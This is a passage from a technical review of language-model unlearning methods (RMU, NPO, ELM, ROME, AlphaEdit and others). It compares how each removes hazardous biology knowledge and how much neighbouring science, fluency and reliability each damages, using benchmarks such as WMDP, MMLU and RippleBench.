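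RMU's forget term reaches its minimum when the activations equal c·u, so RMU avoids the runaway of gradient ascent. The damage comes through words that the forget texts share with other text. The forget term applies equally to every token of a virology paper, whether it is "the", "cell" or the name of a virus. When the retain set is Wikipedia text, the retain term keeps the activations for "the" close to their original values, because the word is so common there. It does much less for technical words that are common in virology papers but rare in the Wikipedia sample. The easiest way for training to satisfy both terms is to scramble the activations whenever such words appear, which also affects the model on lectures about vaccines that use the same words.

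*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by replacing one of the wrong options in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget set. The right answer stayed the same, so the change should not have affected accuracy. But accuracy fell by 19% relative to the original model after RMU, and by 28% and 51% after two versions of NPO with different retain terms. It fell further in RMU models with a larger c, which is a problem because unlearning in deeper layers requires a larger c to work.

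These figures show that one word is enough to cause damage, but they don't estimate everyday damage, because few real exam questions offer a virus as an answer to a question about something else. Peleg and colleagues found a clearer case when they used RMU to make a model forget the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. The altered model broke down at every capitalized "Challenger", even in a question about which letter repeats in the word, but lower-case "challenger" had no effect. The name appeared only in the forget set, so the retain term never required the model to handle it normally.

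Dang and colleagues compare this with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker trains into a model. They also argue that scrambling activations is equivalent to raising the loss on forget text, which would make RMU and NPO two versions of one method. Their derivation assumes a small random push, but RMU's push is large and always in the same direction, so the equivalence is only rough. The experimental result doesn't depend on it, because both kinds of method failed.

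### Erasure of Language Memory

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, set out to give the altered model something definite to imitate. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), trains it towards the output of a model that appears not to know the subject. To build that target, they run the original model on each forget text twice, once after a prompt saying that a specialist in bioweapons wrote it and once after a prompt saying that a novice did. The target probability of each next token is proportional to

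P(token) × (P(token, novice prompt) / P(token, expert prompt))^η

where P(token) is the original model's probability with neither prompt and η sets the strength of the change. The table works through an invented case with η = 1.

| Next word | Original | Expert prompt | Novice prompt | ELM target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A precise technical term | 60% | 80% | 20% | 9% |
| A vague general word | 30% | 15% | 50% | 57% |
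| Anything else | 10% | 5% | 30% | 34% |

The forget term is the cross-entropy between the altered model's predictions and this target, which is lowest when they match. The retain term compares the altered model with the original in the same way on retain text. A third term is meant to keep the model writing fluently when someone raises the forbidden subject. It trains the model to produce passages that continue forget prompts, which are generated from the target probabilities.

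Gandikota and colleagues removed each term of ELM's loss in turn on Zephyr-7B. Without the retain term, the model's MMLU score fell to 23.6%, slightly below random guessing, compared with 56.6% for the full method. The target alone therefore protects almost none of the model's other knowledge. Without the fluency term, the MMLU score barely changed, but the model wrote nonsense about the erased subject. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, stayed fluent without that term.

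ELM changes the weights through low-rank adapters in the early layers. An adapter keeps the original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 4 has about 33,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Gandikota and colleagues found adapters more precise than changing all the weights. But a low-rank edit can still have side effects. The first edit to the three-item memory, −v₁k₁ᵀ, had rank 1, the lowest possible, and still shifted both harmless answers.

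ELM damages adjacent knowledge in its own way, because a bioweapons expert knows more than a novice about virology as well as weapons. When a forget text states an ordinary fact about viruses in technical language, the novice prompt probably makes that fact less likely too, and training toward the target then makes it less likely in the altered model. In one example, Gandikota and colleagues asked the altered model a question suited to a vaccine course, about how a difference between two families of viruses affects their use in vaccine development. It replied that alphaviruses are perhaps "alpha dominant" and that the matter sounded too dangerous to pursue.

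### Five other methods

Later comparisons include several related methods. RMU with latent adversarial training applies RMU while disturbing the model's activations in the way that best restores the target knowledge, so that the model learns to forget despite the disturbance. Representation noising combines gradient ascent with a term that makes the activations on harmful text look like random noise. Representation rerouting trains the activations on target text to point at right angles to the original ones and, like RMU, keeps other activations close to their original values.

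During unlearning, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates attempts to retrain the model on the target and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. PB&J stands for PullBack and proJect, where projecting a list of numbers means keeping only the part that lies along chosen directions.

Latent adversarial training and TAR are designed to make forgetting survive attempts to undo it, which is harder than achieving a low test score. This may require larger changes to the weights, which would be more likely to damage other capabilities that use the same weights.

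### What the retain data protects

All these methods rely on the retain set to mark where forgetting should stop. Peleg and colleagues make the strong claim that the retain set defines the effective forget set. For example, if the forget set is about the *Challenger* disaster and the retain set never mentions the shuttle's earlier flights, nothing in the loss separates the disaster from those flights.

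They tested the idea by changing the training data while keeping the unlearning methods the same. Their first training set had direct questions about the Challenger disaster to forget and questions on related topics to retain. The second, SUITE, added reversed questions to the forget set. It also added three kinds of material to the retain set: other facts about the same shuttle, questions with the same wording about different things, and questions that used the word "Challenger" in another sense. The original model, a Llama with three billion weights, answered 51.1% of the retain test questions correctly. After unlearning with gradient difference, it answered 23.8% correctly with the first set and 45.2% with SUITE, which also improved forgetting.

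Better data recovered most of that loss without changing the training objective, so at least part of the damage that people blame on gradient difference comes from the retain set. Peleg and colleagues write that both forgetting and retention improved for every method except RMU, but in their results NPO's retain score fell from 40.8% to 39.8%. RMU's retention improved slightly with the new data, but it still forgot poorly.

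The retain data for hazardous biology is usually far coarser than SUITE. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) used the same collection to test RMU and ELM on biosecurity, and Dang and colleagues also used it. A large general collection protects grammar and common facts well, but it does little to protect undergraduate-level knowledge of how viruses replicate.

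The amount of retain data matters as well as its subject. To limit computation, Maini and colleagues drew no more retain questions than forget questions in each pass. When they removed 10 authors, with 20 questions each, five passes could cover at most 1,000 of the 3,800 questions about the remaining authors. Scores on the remaining authors fell sharply under gradient difference, even though all 3,800 questions were in the retain set.

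Training on retain questions also makes them a poor test of what the model kept, because the model learns their answers. With the first *Challenger* training set, NPO raised the model's score on the retain questions used in training from 27.7% to 76.5%. On new questions about topics equally close to the disaster, the score fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reports the same effect on TOFU, where models altered with NPO score higher for general usefulness than the original model because the test includes the retain set.

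## How much ordinary science is lost along with hazardous biology?

Because a model learns the answers to its retain questions, the most informative early evidence comes from exams not used in the unlearning. In 2024, Li and colleagues gave such exams to three open models before and after using RMU to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The scores below are percentages, with 25% expected from guessing, except for MT-Bench, a conversation test in which GPT-4 grades the replies. GPT-4's own replies scored 9.13 on MT-Bench.

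| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (target) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity (target) | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
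| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

After RMU, Mixtral scored almost the same on virology as on hazardous biology, and the other two models scored lower on virology. Judging by these scores, RMU removed exam-level virology about as thoroughly as the hazardous biology it targeted. College biology scores fell far less. Zephyr-7B started 43 points above chance in college biology and lost about 11% of that margin, compared with 97% of its margin in virology. The college biology exam has only 144 questions, so Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B each answered seven fewer correctly, and Mixtral two fewer. Differences that small could be partly luck, although all three models' scores fell.

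Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry, so it serves as a comparison. Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP chemistry questions stayed at 45.8%, while Mixtral's fell by 0.5 points and Yi-34B's by 3.2. The damage therefore depended on subject matter and had little to do with danger, since Zephyr-7B lost nearly all its measurable virology, most of it harmless, but kept its hazardous chemistry.

This was a good result for the time. The same researchers tried three older methods on Zephyr-7B. These methods left its WMDP biology score between 44% and 60% and lowered its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points. The researchers still wrote that RMU "unlearns too much" in virology and computer security.

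### Removing economics, law or physics

Subjects unrelated to weapons show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues also used RMU to make Zephyr-7B forget economics, law or physics, with openly licensed textbooks as the forget sets. For each removed subject, they chose a closely related one that the model should keep.

| Removed subject | Score on it | Neighbour to keep | Score on it | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
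| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 | 58.6 → 57.1 |

The last column overstates the side effects, because MMLU includes the removed subjects. Law alone supplies nearly an eighth of its questions.

Scores on jurisprudence, the theory of law, collapsed along with scores on law. In econometrics, which applies statistics to economic data, the model answered only about five fewer of the 114 questions correctly. This is probably because a law textbook covers much of what a jurisprudence exam asks, while an introductory economics textbook contains little econometrics. In mathematics, Zephyr-7B started only 9.6 points above guessing and fell 5.4 points, losing more than half of that margin. Some of that drop may be noise, since the scores were so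 close to chance.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, used the same test to compare RMU with their own method. Their RMU scores match the earlier ones to the decimal, so the two papers almost certainly report the same measurements and shouldn't count as separate evidence. Their own method doesn't change the model's weights. A small separate classifier flags questions that appear to concern the removed subject, and the software scrambles those questions before the main model processes them. With this method, the model's scores on econometrics, jurisprudence and mathematics did not change, and its scores on the removed subjects fell below 25%.

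The model still has the knowledge, so this isn't unlearning in the sense used here. But it shows that a program can reliably tell a law question from a jurisprudence question. The jurisprudence loss under RMU therefore can't be due to the exam questions being too similar to separate.

Liu and colleagues also tried instructing the model to give wrong answers to questions on the subject being removed. When that subject was law, the model's law score fell from 45.0% to 41.1% and its jurisprudence score from 74.1% to 66.7%. (Their starting score for law is lower than the one in the table, perhaps because the two groups averaged the law exams differently.) The instruction changed no weights, but it lowered the score more in jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, than in law. So a loss in a neighbouring subject is not always a sign of shared weights, since the model may sometimes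 apply an instruction too broadly.

Maini and colleagues had already found on TOFU, the test with invented authors, that scores fell more for material closer to the forget set. The drop was largest for the invented authors the model should have kept, smaller for real authors, and smallest for general facts about the world. But the kept authors were close to the forgotten ones in training as well as in subject, because the model had learned all 200 invented authors in the same round and in the same question-and-answer form.

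All these tests cover subjects at just two or three distances from hazardous biology, which researchers picked by hand. They leave out most of the subjects that people at a hospital or university would want to know about, such as allergies, immunology or DNA sequencing.

### The ripple curve

Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues released *RippleBench* in December 2025 to measure how much knowledge models lose at every distance from the target. They later added human checks and more base models.

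They start with the loss on one topic. If U(θ, c) is the accuracy of a model with weights θ on questions about topic c, and θ′ stands for the weights after unlearning, the loss is

Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c)

The ripple curve plots the average of Δ(c) over all topics at distance x from the target. If the original model answers four of five questions about rhinoviruses correctly and the altered model answers three, the loss on that topic is 20 points. Averaging it with the losses on every other topic at the same distance gives one point on the curve. A curve that starts high and falls to zero means the model forgot the target but kept everything remote from it, while one that stays high means the model got worse at everything.

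The definition leaves open what distance means. It could be the number of links between two topics in a database or a measure of how similar two texts are. Rinberg and colleagues built their version from Wikipedia in four stages.

First, a language model assigned a topic to each of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions. For instance, a question about anthrax toxin got the topic *Bacillus anthracis*. Many questions shared a topic, so there were 584 seed topics.

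Next, a search tool called WikiRAG ranked other Wikipedia articles by how close they were to each seed. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that another model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool returned the 1,000 nearest articles for every seed, and an article's distance is its place in that ranking. For the seed "Influenza B virus", the distances look like this:

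| Distance | Examples of articles |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| Over 500 | Berkeley DB (a database program), lists of films |

In the third stage, a language model extracted facts from each article and another wrote five multiple-choice questions from them. This produced 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics. In the last stage, the original and altered models answered the questions.

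The benchmark's size makes small losses easier to detect. It has about 2,700 questions at each distance, so chance typically shifts a score there by about 1 point, compared with about 4 points on MMLU virology.

### Did the questions make sense?

Language models did most of this work, so Rinberg and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check each stage. Because most of the biology was too specialized for these workers, they checked a subset of questions that a language model had labelled easy, along with a second benchmark built the same way from 100 school-level topics such as photosynthesis and the Second World War.

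To test the distances, workers chose which of two topics was more closely related to a seed topic. On the biology subset, they agreed with the ranking 62% of the time and disagreed 15% of the time. Otherwise, they answered that the two were equally related or that they didn't know. When one topic was among the ten nearest and the other was remote, agreement rose to between 85% and 97%. When both were remote, for example one at a distance of 200 and the other at 700, agreement fell to about half, no better than chance. The ranking can therefore separate near topics from far ones, but it gives little information about the order of topics beyond the first hundred or so.

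In another check, workers answered 76% of the biology questions correctly with the extracted facts and 48% without them, and the gap was about the same at every distance. So the facts usually contained the answer, and the questions weren't obvious without them. Workers also matched articles to their topics 85% of the time and questions to their topics 96% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

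More than a fifth of the workers' answers were wrong even with the facts on the screen. They earned five cents a task, so some errors may come from carelessness, but others may come from faulty questions. These checks didn't cover the specialist questions, where a language model is more likely to have misread its source and a layperson wouldn't notice.

### What the curves look like

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights: gradient difference, RMU, RMU with latent adversarial training, representation noising, representation rerouting, ELM, TAR and PB&J. They used altered models from another team, which had published eight successive versions for each method.

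All eight methods reduced accuracy most near the target and generally less as distance grew. At distance 1, gradient difference and TAR cut accuracy by more than 25% relative to the original model, and accuracy stayed well below the original's at every distance. ELM recovered smoothly with distance. Representation rerouting and PB&J reduced accuracy less near the target and came close to the original model's accuracy at large distances.

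Some loss was still visible past distance 50. In the ranking for influenza, rhinoviruses, which cause the common cold, first appear at about that distance. Earlier tests of the same altered models had found little loss on unrelated benchmarks.

The persistent losses under gradient difference and TAR look more like general damage to the model than removal of knowledge about one subject. Gradient difference's unbounded forget term could cause such damage, as could the larger weight changes that TAR may need.

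At distances of 1, 50 and 500, methods that caused more forgetting near the target also tended to cause more further out. A method with a gentle curve may therefore be more precise, or it may just have removed less knowledge. Only a comparison at equal forgetting could show which, so the curves don't establish that PB&J is a better method than TAR.

The curves also changed during training. RMU's accuracy fell steadily from one version to the next. ELM's fell at first and then partly recovered, and gradient difference followed a similar pattern with a sharper initial fall. A comparison partway through training could therefore rank the methods differently from one at the end. The small bumps in the curves occur at the same distances for all the models because some distances happen to have harder questions, so they don't reflect differences between the methods.

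### Can a distant article be close to the target?

The losses at large distances need more caution because the benchmark measures distance separately from each of its 584 seeds. An article far from one seed may be close to another. For example, "Plasmid" ranks fifth for the seed "Horizontal gene transfer", but it might rank 700th for a seed about a historical attack. The model's loss on plasmids would then count at both distances. On average, each question appears at nearly eight distances.

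This can make damage look more widespread than it is. If a tenth of the articles at distance 700 are close neighbours of some other seed and have lost 20 points each, the curve will show a loss of 2 points there even if the model has lost no knowledge of unrelated subjects. Rinberg and colleagues considered counting each article only at its smallest distance but decided against it for simplicity. Counting that way would better test whether unlearning virology harms a model's knowledge of databases and films.

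Repeated articles can't explain the whole difference between methods, since every method was tested on the same questions. PB&J and representation rerouting stayed near the original accuracy at large distances despite the repeats. But the repeats lower measured accuracy at large distances more for methods with heavy losses near the target, so the gap between TAR and PB&J at that range may be partly an artefact.

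### Does the base model matter?

Rinberg and colleagues repeated the ELM test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B, and the RMU test on Zephyr-7B. For each method, the loss curves looked much the same on every model tested. The researchers suggest that the curve's shape depends on the unlearning method rather than the base model, which seems to conflict with the idea that a model's internal structure determines the damage.

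The evidence is more limited than it first appears. ELM has results on four models, RMU on two, and the other six methods only on Llama3. The four models aren't fully independent, because Zephyr-7B is a further-trained version of Mistral-7B. All four date from 2023 or 2024, and none has more than 34 billion weights. They learned from broadly similar text, so they may represent biology in similar ways, in which case we would expect similar curves.

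### The gap next to the target

In most of the altered models, accuracy was much higher on the questions at distance 1 than on the WMDP questions, which seems to conflict with the wide ripples. Rinberg and colleagues call this "the bomb next door". A model can appear to have forgotten a subject when tested on WMDP and still answer many questions about the most closely related topics.

They conclude that current methods suppress particular examples more than the concept behind them, and that WMDP scores overstate how much a model has forgotten. They also suggest that some apparent neighbours are not real ones, because a word can have two meanings. The gap is smaller when they plot accuracy against embedding similarity instead of rank. The first few articles in a ranking may be almost equally similar to the seed, so ranks would exaggerate their differences.

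The gap may also exist partly because the two sets of questions come from different sources. Experts wrote the WMDP questions from the research papers that also serve as the forget set, while a language model wrote the neighbouring questions from Wikipedia. Unlearning with those papers directly targets the facts in the WMDP questions, few of which may appear in an encyclopedia article on the same virus. Part of the gap could therefore come from unlearning removing research-level details more than general knowledge, which is roughly what a developer would want.

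Rinberg and colleagues argue that the human checks rule out a flaw in the benchmark, because question quality did not fall with distance. But those checks compared generated questions with each other, and the gap in scores is between generated questions and expert ones. The benchmark also contains 2,466 generated questions about the seed topics. Comparing scores on those with scores at distance 1 would remove the difference in source.

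The answer key may also add to the gap. The correct option is C in 44.1% of the generated questions and A in only 10.2%, so a model that has lost all its biology would score 44% if it always picked C and 10% if it always picked A. Rinberg and colleagues say this imbalance doesn't affect their measure of loss, because the original and altered models answer the same questions. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change a model's bias toward particular letters, and a badly damaged model may well default to one letter.

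### When is a loss near the target a fault?

Rinberg and colleagues expect most people to want a large loss near the target and a small one far away, but they leave the shape of the curve in between to whoever uses the model. They think a completely flat curve would probably be bad, because it would mean too much damage to distant subjects and too little to the target.

Even at distance zero, a large loss isn't always desirable. The seed topics include smallpox and botulinum toxin, but also *Salmonella*, antibiotic resistance, gene therapy, laboratory biosafety and atropine, a drug that treats slow heart rhythms and nerve agent poisoning. Li and colleagues had tried to keep protective knowledge out of WMDP, but turning their questions into topics brought some of it back.

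The nearest neighbours are just as mixed. Horizontal gene transfer's nearest neighbours include genetic recombination and plasmids, which any introductory genetics course covers. The nearest neighbours of the 2001 anthrax attacks include an article on turning anthrax into a weapon and another about a 1995 bombing campaign in France. If a model lost all of these, it would lose some knowledge its developer wanted removed, along with some basic genetics and recent history, and the ripple curve would average these losses together.

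As a result, two different models can have the same curve. If half the topics near a seed are hazardous, one model might lose 30 points on the hazardous half and nothing on the rest, while another loses 15 points on both. Both models lose 15 points on average. To tell them apart, a developer would need experts to label each topic by hazard, perhaps with the green, yellow and red levels that Li and colleagues use, and then plot loss against distance separately for each level.

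Li and colleagues argue that developers could remove knowledge of historical bioweapons programmes without doing much harm to general biology or to work on countermeasures. Historians and arms inspectors would miss it, though a vaccine laboratory might not. They think cybersecurity is a worse candidate, because defenders use most of the same knowledge as attackers. On that view, the 38 points that Yi-34B lost in computer security are harder to justify than an equal loss of knowledge about old weapons programmes.

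A fairer baseline than zero loss would be the ripple curve of a model never trained on the hazardous text.

### What the questions and distances can't measure

Embedding distance measures how similar two articles are, not whether one piece of knowledge depends on another. A researcher running a vaccine trial needs statistics, but the Wikipedia article on confidence intervals doesn't resemble the one on smallpox. If unlearning damaged the model's statistics, the loss would appear far out on the ripple curve, or might not appear at all, because the benchmark only covers articles that rank among the nearest 1,000 for some seed.

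Ambiguous names cause other errors. Agent Orange is the name of both a herbicide that the US military used in Vietnam and a punk band, so the article closest to that seed is about an album. Another seed, "Aerosol science", was closest to a group of articles that included one on the Vaghela dynasty of medieval India. Rinberg and colleagues found surprising matches of this kind in fewer than 1% of the cases they reviewed.

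The same rank can also mean different degrees of relatedness in different subjects. Wikipedia has so many articles on viruses that the 400th neighbour of influenza may still be about medicine, while the 50th neighbour of a topic with few related articles may already be irrelevant. A curve that averages over all the seeds therefore mixes closely related articles with unrelated ones at the same rank.

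Multiple-choice tests can overstate how much knowledge a model has lost, because an altered model may fail a question over a single word in it, as Dang and colleagues showed with "SARS-CoV-2". Questions on topics close to the hazardous material contain more virus names, so some of the wrong answers there may come from the model's reaction to those names rather than from missing facts. Asking about the same facts in words that don't appear in the forget set would help separate the two causes.

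Multiple-choice tests can also hide losses. Li and colleagues note that a model can pick the right option from memory without understanding the concept, and they suggest that open-ended conversation may be a more promising test. A model that can still pick the right answer from four options may no longer be able to give a medical student a correct, coherent explanation of why a vaccine needs a booster.

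## Can removing facts damage writing and reasoning?

A model that can pick the right option but can't explain it has lost something other than the fact. Exam scores don't separate the different kinds of harm. After unlearning, a model may write less fluently, reason or calculate less well, give more false answers, or behave differently, for instance by refusing fewer requests. Researchers measure fluency with perplexity or by grading written answers, and reasoning with problems in logic, mathematics and code. They test truthfulness with questions that invite common errors, and behaviour mostly by counting refusals.

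### Fluency

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token on ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, measured perplexity on web text before and after applying two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent with a retain term. They used these methods to make models forget either Wikipedia's biology articles or the WMDP material on biology and cybersecurity.

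| Perplexity | Zephyr-7B | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.9 | 13.6 |
| RMU, WMDP | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| RMU, Wikipedia biology | 10.3 | 38.6 |
| LLMU, WMDP | 30,300 | 25.7 |
| LLMU, Wikipedia biology | 2.13 billion | 2,870 |

Zephyr-7B chooses among 32,000 tokens, so random guessing would give a perplexity of 32,000. A perplexity of two billion is far worse, so the model must be giving almost no probability to words that people use, which an unbounded forget term rewards.

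Yet every altered model in the table scored above 50% on MMLU and above 5 out of 10 on MT-Bench, because Doshi and Stickland searched for versions that passed both thresholds. A small share of very bad predictions can greatly increase perplexity. If a model had a perplexity of 10 on 90% of its tokens and gave each of the other 10% a probability of 10⁻²⁰, its overall perplexity would be about 800.

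Different measures can also rank methods in opposite orders. Removing Wikipedia's biology from Llama lowered its accuracy on other MMLU subjects from 64.1% to 60.7% with LLMU and to 54.6% with RMU. LLMU did less harm on that measure, but it left the model with a perplexity 74 times as high. Removing the WMDP material with LLMU less than doubled Llama's perplexity but lowered its MT-Bench score from 8.07 to 5.17.

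Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, not how well it writes. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to stop OLMo-2 7B, an open model, from reciting memorized text. Both raised its perplexity from 19 to about 23 (lower is better). One of them, Balanced Subnet, uses gradient ascent to choose which weights to switch off. It made the model write nonsense after most memorized passages and some ordinary prompts. Given "The opposite of up is", the model answered "down" and then repeated the word "measure".

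Such nonsense does well on most measures of forgetting because it doesn't contain the forbidden answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found that gradient ascent earned near-perfect forgetting scores by making sentences incomprehensible. The study therefore had another language model rate the answers from 0 to 5 for both readability and difference from the original answers.

Fluency seems to depend on what the model learns to write in place of the target. In *To Forget or Not?*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) made two 7-billion-parameter chat models forget private details and copyrighted material. Gradient ascent and training on random answers both raised perplexity. Training on the most likely wrong tokens kept perplexity low, probably because those tokens still made plausible sentences. However, this method was poor at separating what the model should forget from what it should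 keep.

### Editing one fact at a time

Researchers can also change a single fact with a calculated edit to the weights. If an edit this small has wide side effects, removing a whole subject probably does too.

The best-known editor is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats one weight matrix as a key-value memory, like the matrix W in the three-item example. To change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, ROME takes the activations for "Eiffel Tower" as the key, k, and searches for a new value, v, that makes the model answer "Rome". The search is also meant to preserve the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still identifies it as a tower.

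The edit D then has to close the gap r = v − Wk, so it must satisfy Dk = r. Of the edits that do, ROME chooses the one that shifts the answers to ordinary keys least, measured by the average squared shift:

D = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C records how large each entry of a key typically is and how the entries vary together. ROME estimates it from sample text, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) explains.

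Suppose keys have two entries and k is (0.6, 0.8). In ordinary text, the square of the first entry averages 0.9, the square of the second averages 0.1, and the two entries are uncorrelated. The smallest edit is r times the row (0.6, 0.8). ROME's edit is r times the row (0.10, 1.18), which relies mostly on the entry that is usually small in ordinary text. This lowers the average squared shift from 0.39 to 0.15, in units of the squared length of r. But for a rare key such as (0, 1), the shift grows from 0.8r to 1.18r. ROME therefore reduces the shift on common text partly by increasing it for rare knowledge.

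MEMIT extends the method to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers, each of which makes part of the change still needed. According to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), MEMIT solves a least-squares problem in each layer, with some terms that preserve the associations already stored and others that fit the new keys to the new values. Because the solution is a compromise between the two, it may shift existing answers slightly.

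### How a single edit can break a model

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to teach GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. After this one edit, the model could no longer write coherent text, and its scores on three general tests fell nearly to the level of random guessing.

Most edits did not cause this kind of damage. Yang and colleagues made thousands of edits, each to a fresh copy of GPT-J, using facts from two standard collections, ZsRE and CounterFact. None of the ZsRE edits caused a collapse, but some of the CounterFact edits did. The 30 CounterFact-edited models with the highest perplexity all did much worse on tests of common sense and text completion. A single ROME edit also raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B to 9,613.

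The usual check for side effects, called locality, can miss these collapses. It tests whether the model still gives its old answer to an unrelated prompt. Yang and colleagues compared two edits to GPT-2 XL:

| Edit | Locality | Perplexity | PIQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's software Motion becomes a Microsoft product | 1 | 6,275 | 54.6% |
| Vanderbilt University moves from Nashville to Toronto | 0 | 68 | 70.8% |

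PIQA questions have two options, so the model that passed the locality check scored barely better than chance, while the one that failed still worked fairly well.

ROME's formula suggests one way a single edit could do so much damage. It divides by kᵀC⁻¹k, so the edit will be very large if that number is close to zero for some key.

Repeated edits can break a model even if each one is moderate. Yang and colleagues collected facts that had each caused a collapse when edited alone, then edited these facts one after another, using four editing methods on three models. Nearly every combination of method and model collapsed within a few dozen edits. The facts were chosen as hard cases, so a random sequence would probably take longer to cause a collapse.

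One explanation for the collapses is that the edits increase the weight norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A hundred equally large edits change the matrix ten times as much as one edit if their directions are unrelated, and a hundred times as much if they all point the same way. The edited layer may then add so much to the model's running total that the other layers' contributions have little effect. Damage to particular directions that the model uses for many texts could also explain the collapses. Repeating the edits while holding the norm fixed would help to distinguish between these explanations.

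### Do newer editors avoid the damage?

AlphaEdit, a 2025 method, restricts edits to directions that a sample of protected knowledge does not use. If the columns of the matrix K₀ are the protected keys, AlphaEdit calculates a projection P such that PK₀ = 0 and applies only edits of the form DP. Because DPK₀ = 0, the layer's outputs for the protected keys stay the same however large the edit is.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original tests with 2,000 edits per model. The edits to Llama3-8B succeeded 99% of the time, but its score on CounterFact prompts about closely related subjects, which the edits should not have affected, fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. GPT-J's score fell from 83.4% to 75.7%. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the keys in the protected sample, and a neighbouring fact may have a key outside that sample.

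They then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000, as the original study had reported, but declined after about 5,000. At that scale, initially capable models also got worse at answering questions about a passage, completing descriptions of everyday events and refusing unsafe requests.

Thousands of edits is a great improvement on dozens, but there is probably still a limit, as in the memory with three-number keys. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but AlphaEdit is also designed to preserve each batch of earlier edits, which leaves less room for later ones. Removing hazardous biology one fact at a time could easily take more than 5,000 edits.

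### Replacing facts with refusals

An editor can also make a model unlearn a fact by changing its answer to "I don't know". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-2-7B in *Editing as Unlearning*. In one test, the model had to forget 40 facts about the world from its original training. In another, it had to forget 20 facts from invented contracts, which it had learned in a later round of training. Scores are the share of the right answer's words that appear in the model's answer. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.82 on world facts and 1.00 on contracts.

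| Method | World facts to forget | World facts to keep | Contracts to forget | Contracts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

WISE keeps its edits in a side memory. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit and WISE are strong unlearning methods, especially for knowledge from the original training. The results for world facts on Llama support this, but AlphaEdit lost three-quarters of the contract knowledge it was supposed to keep. After WISE's edits, Mistral-7B scored only 0.13 on the world facts it was supposed to keep. The contracts follow a fixed structure, so their keys may overlap more than those of assorted world facts, which would make selective edits harder.

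ROME failed in both tests, and the researchers blame excessive changes to the weights. Many questions can share one refusal, so they reduced those changes by merging 80 questions into 16 groups of five and making one edit per group. ROME then did about as well as AlphaEdit. This supports the idea that damage accumulates with the number of edits, though merging also changes the text of each edit.

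Their comparison also shows that unlearning can lead to false answers. After gradient difference, a model asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* replied that Jane Austen was born on 16 November 1752. The date is 23 years too early, and the reply still names the author. After AlphaEdit, the model answered "204 years ago." Twenty people rated such answers for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers after gradient difference averaged about 1.6, compared with 2.6 for a method that trains the model to prefer "I don't know".

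A fluent false answer may harm users more than gibberish, because they have no reason to doubt it. Some methods produce these answers almost by design, as NPO did with the invented authors. In medicine, a developer would probably prefer a model that answers "I don't know."

### Reasoning and arithmetic

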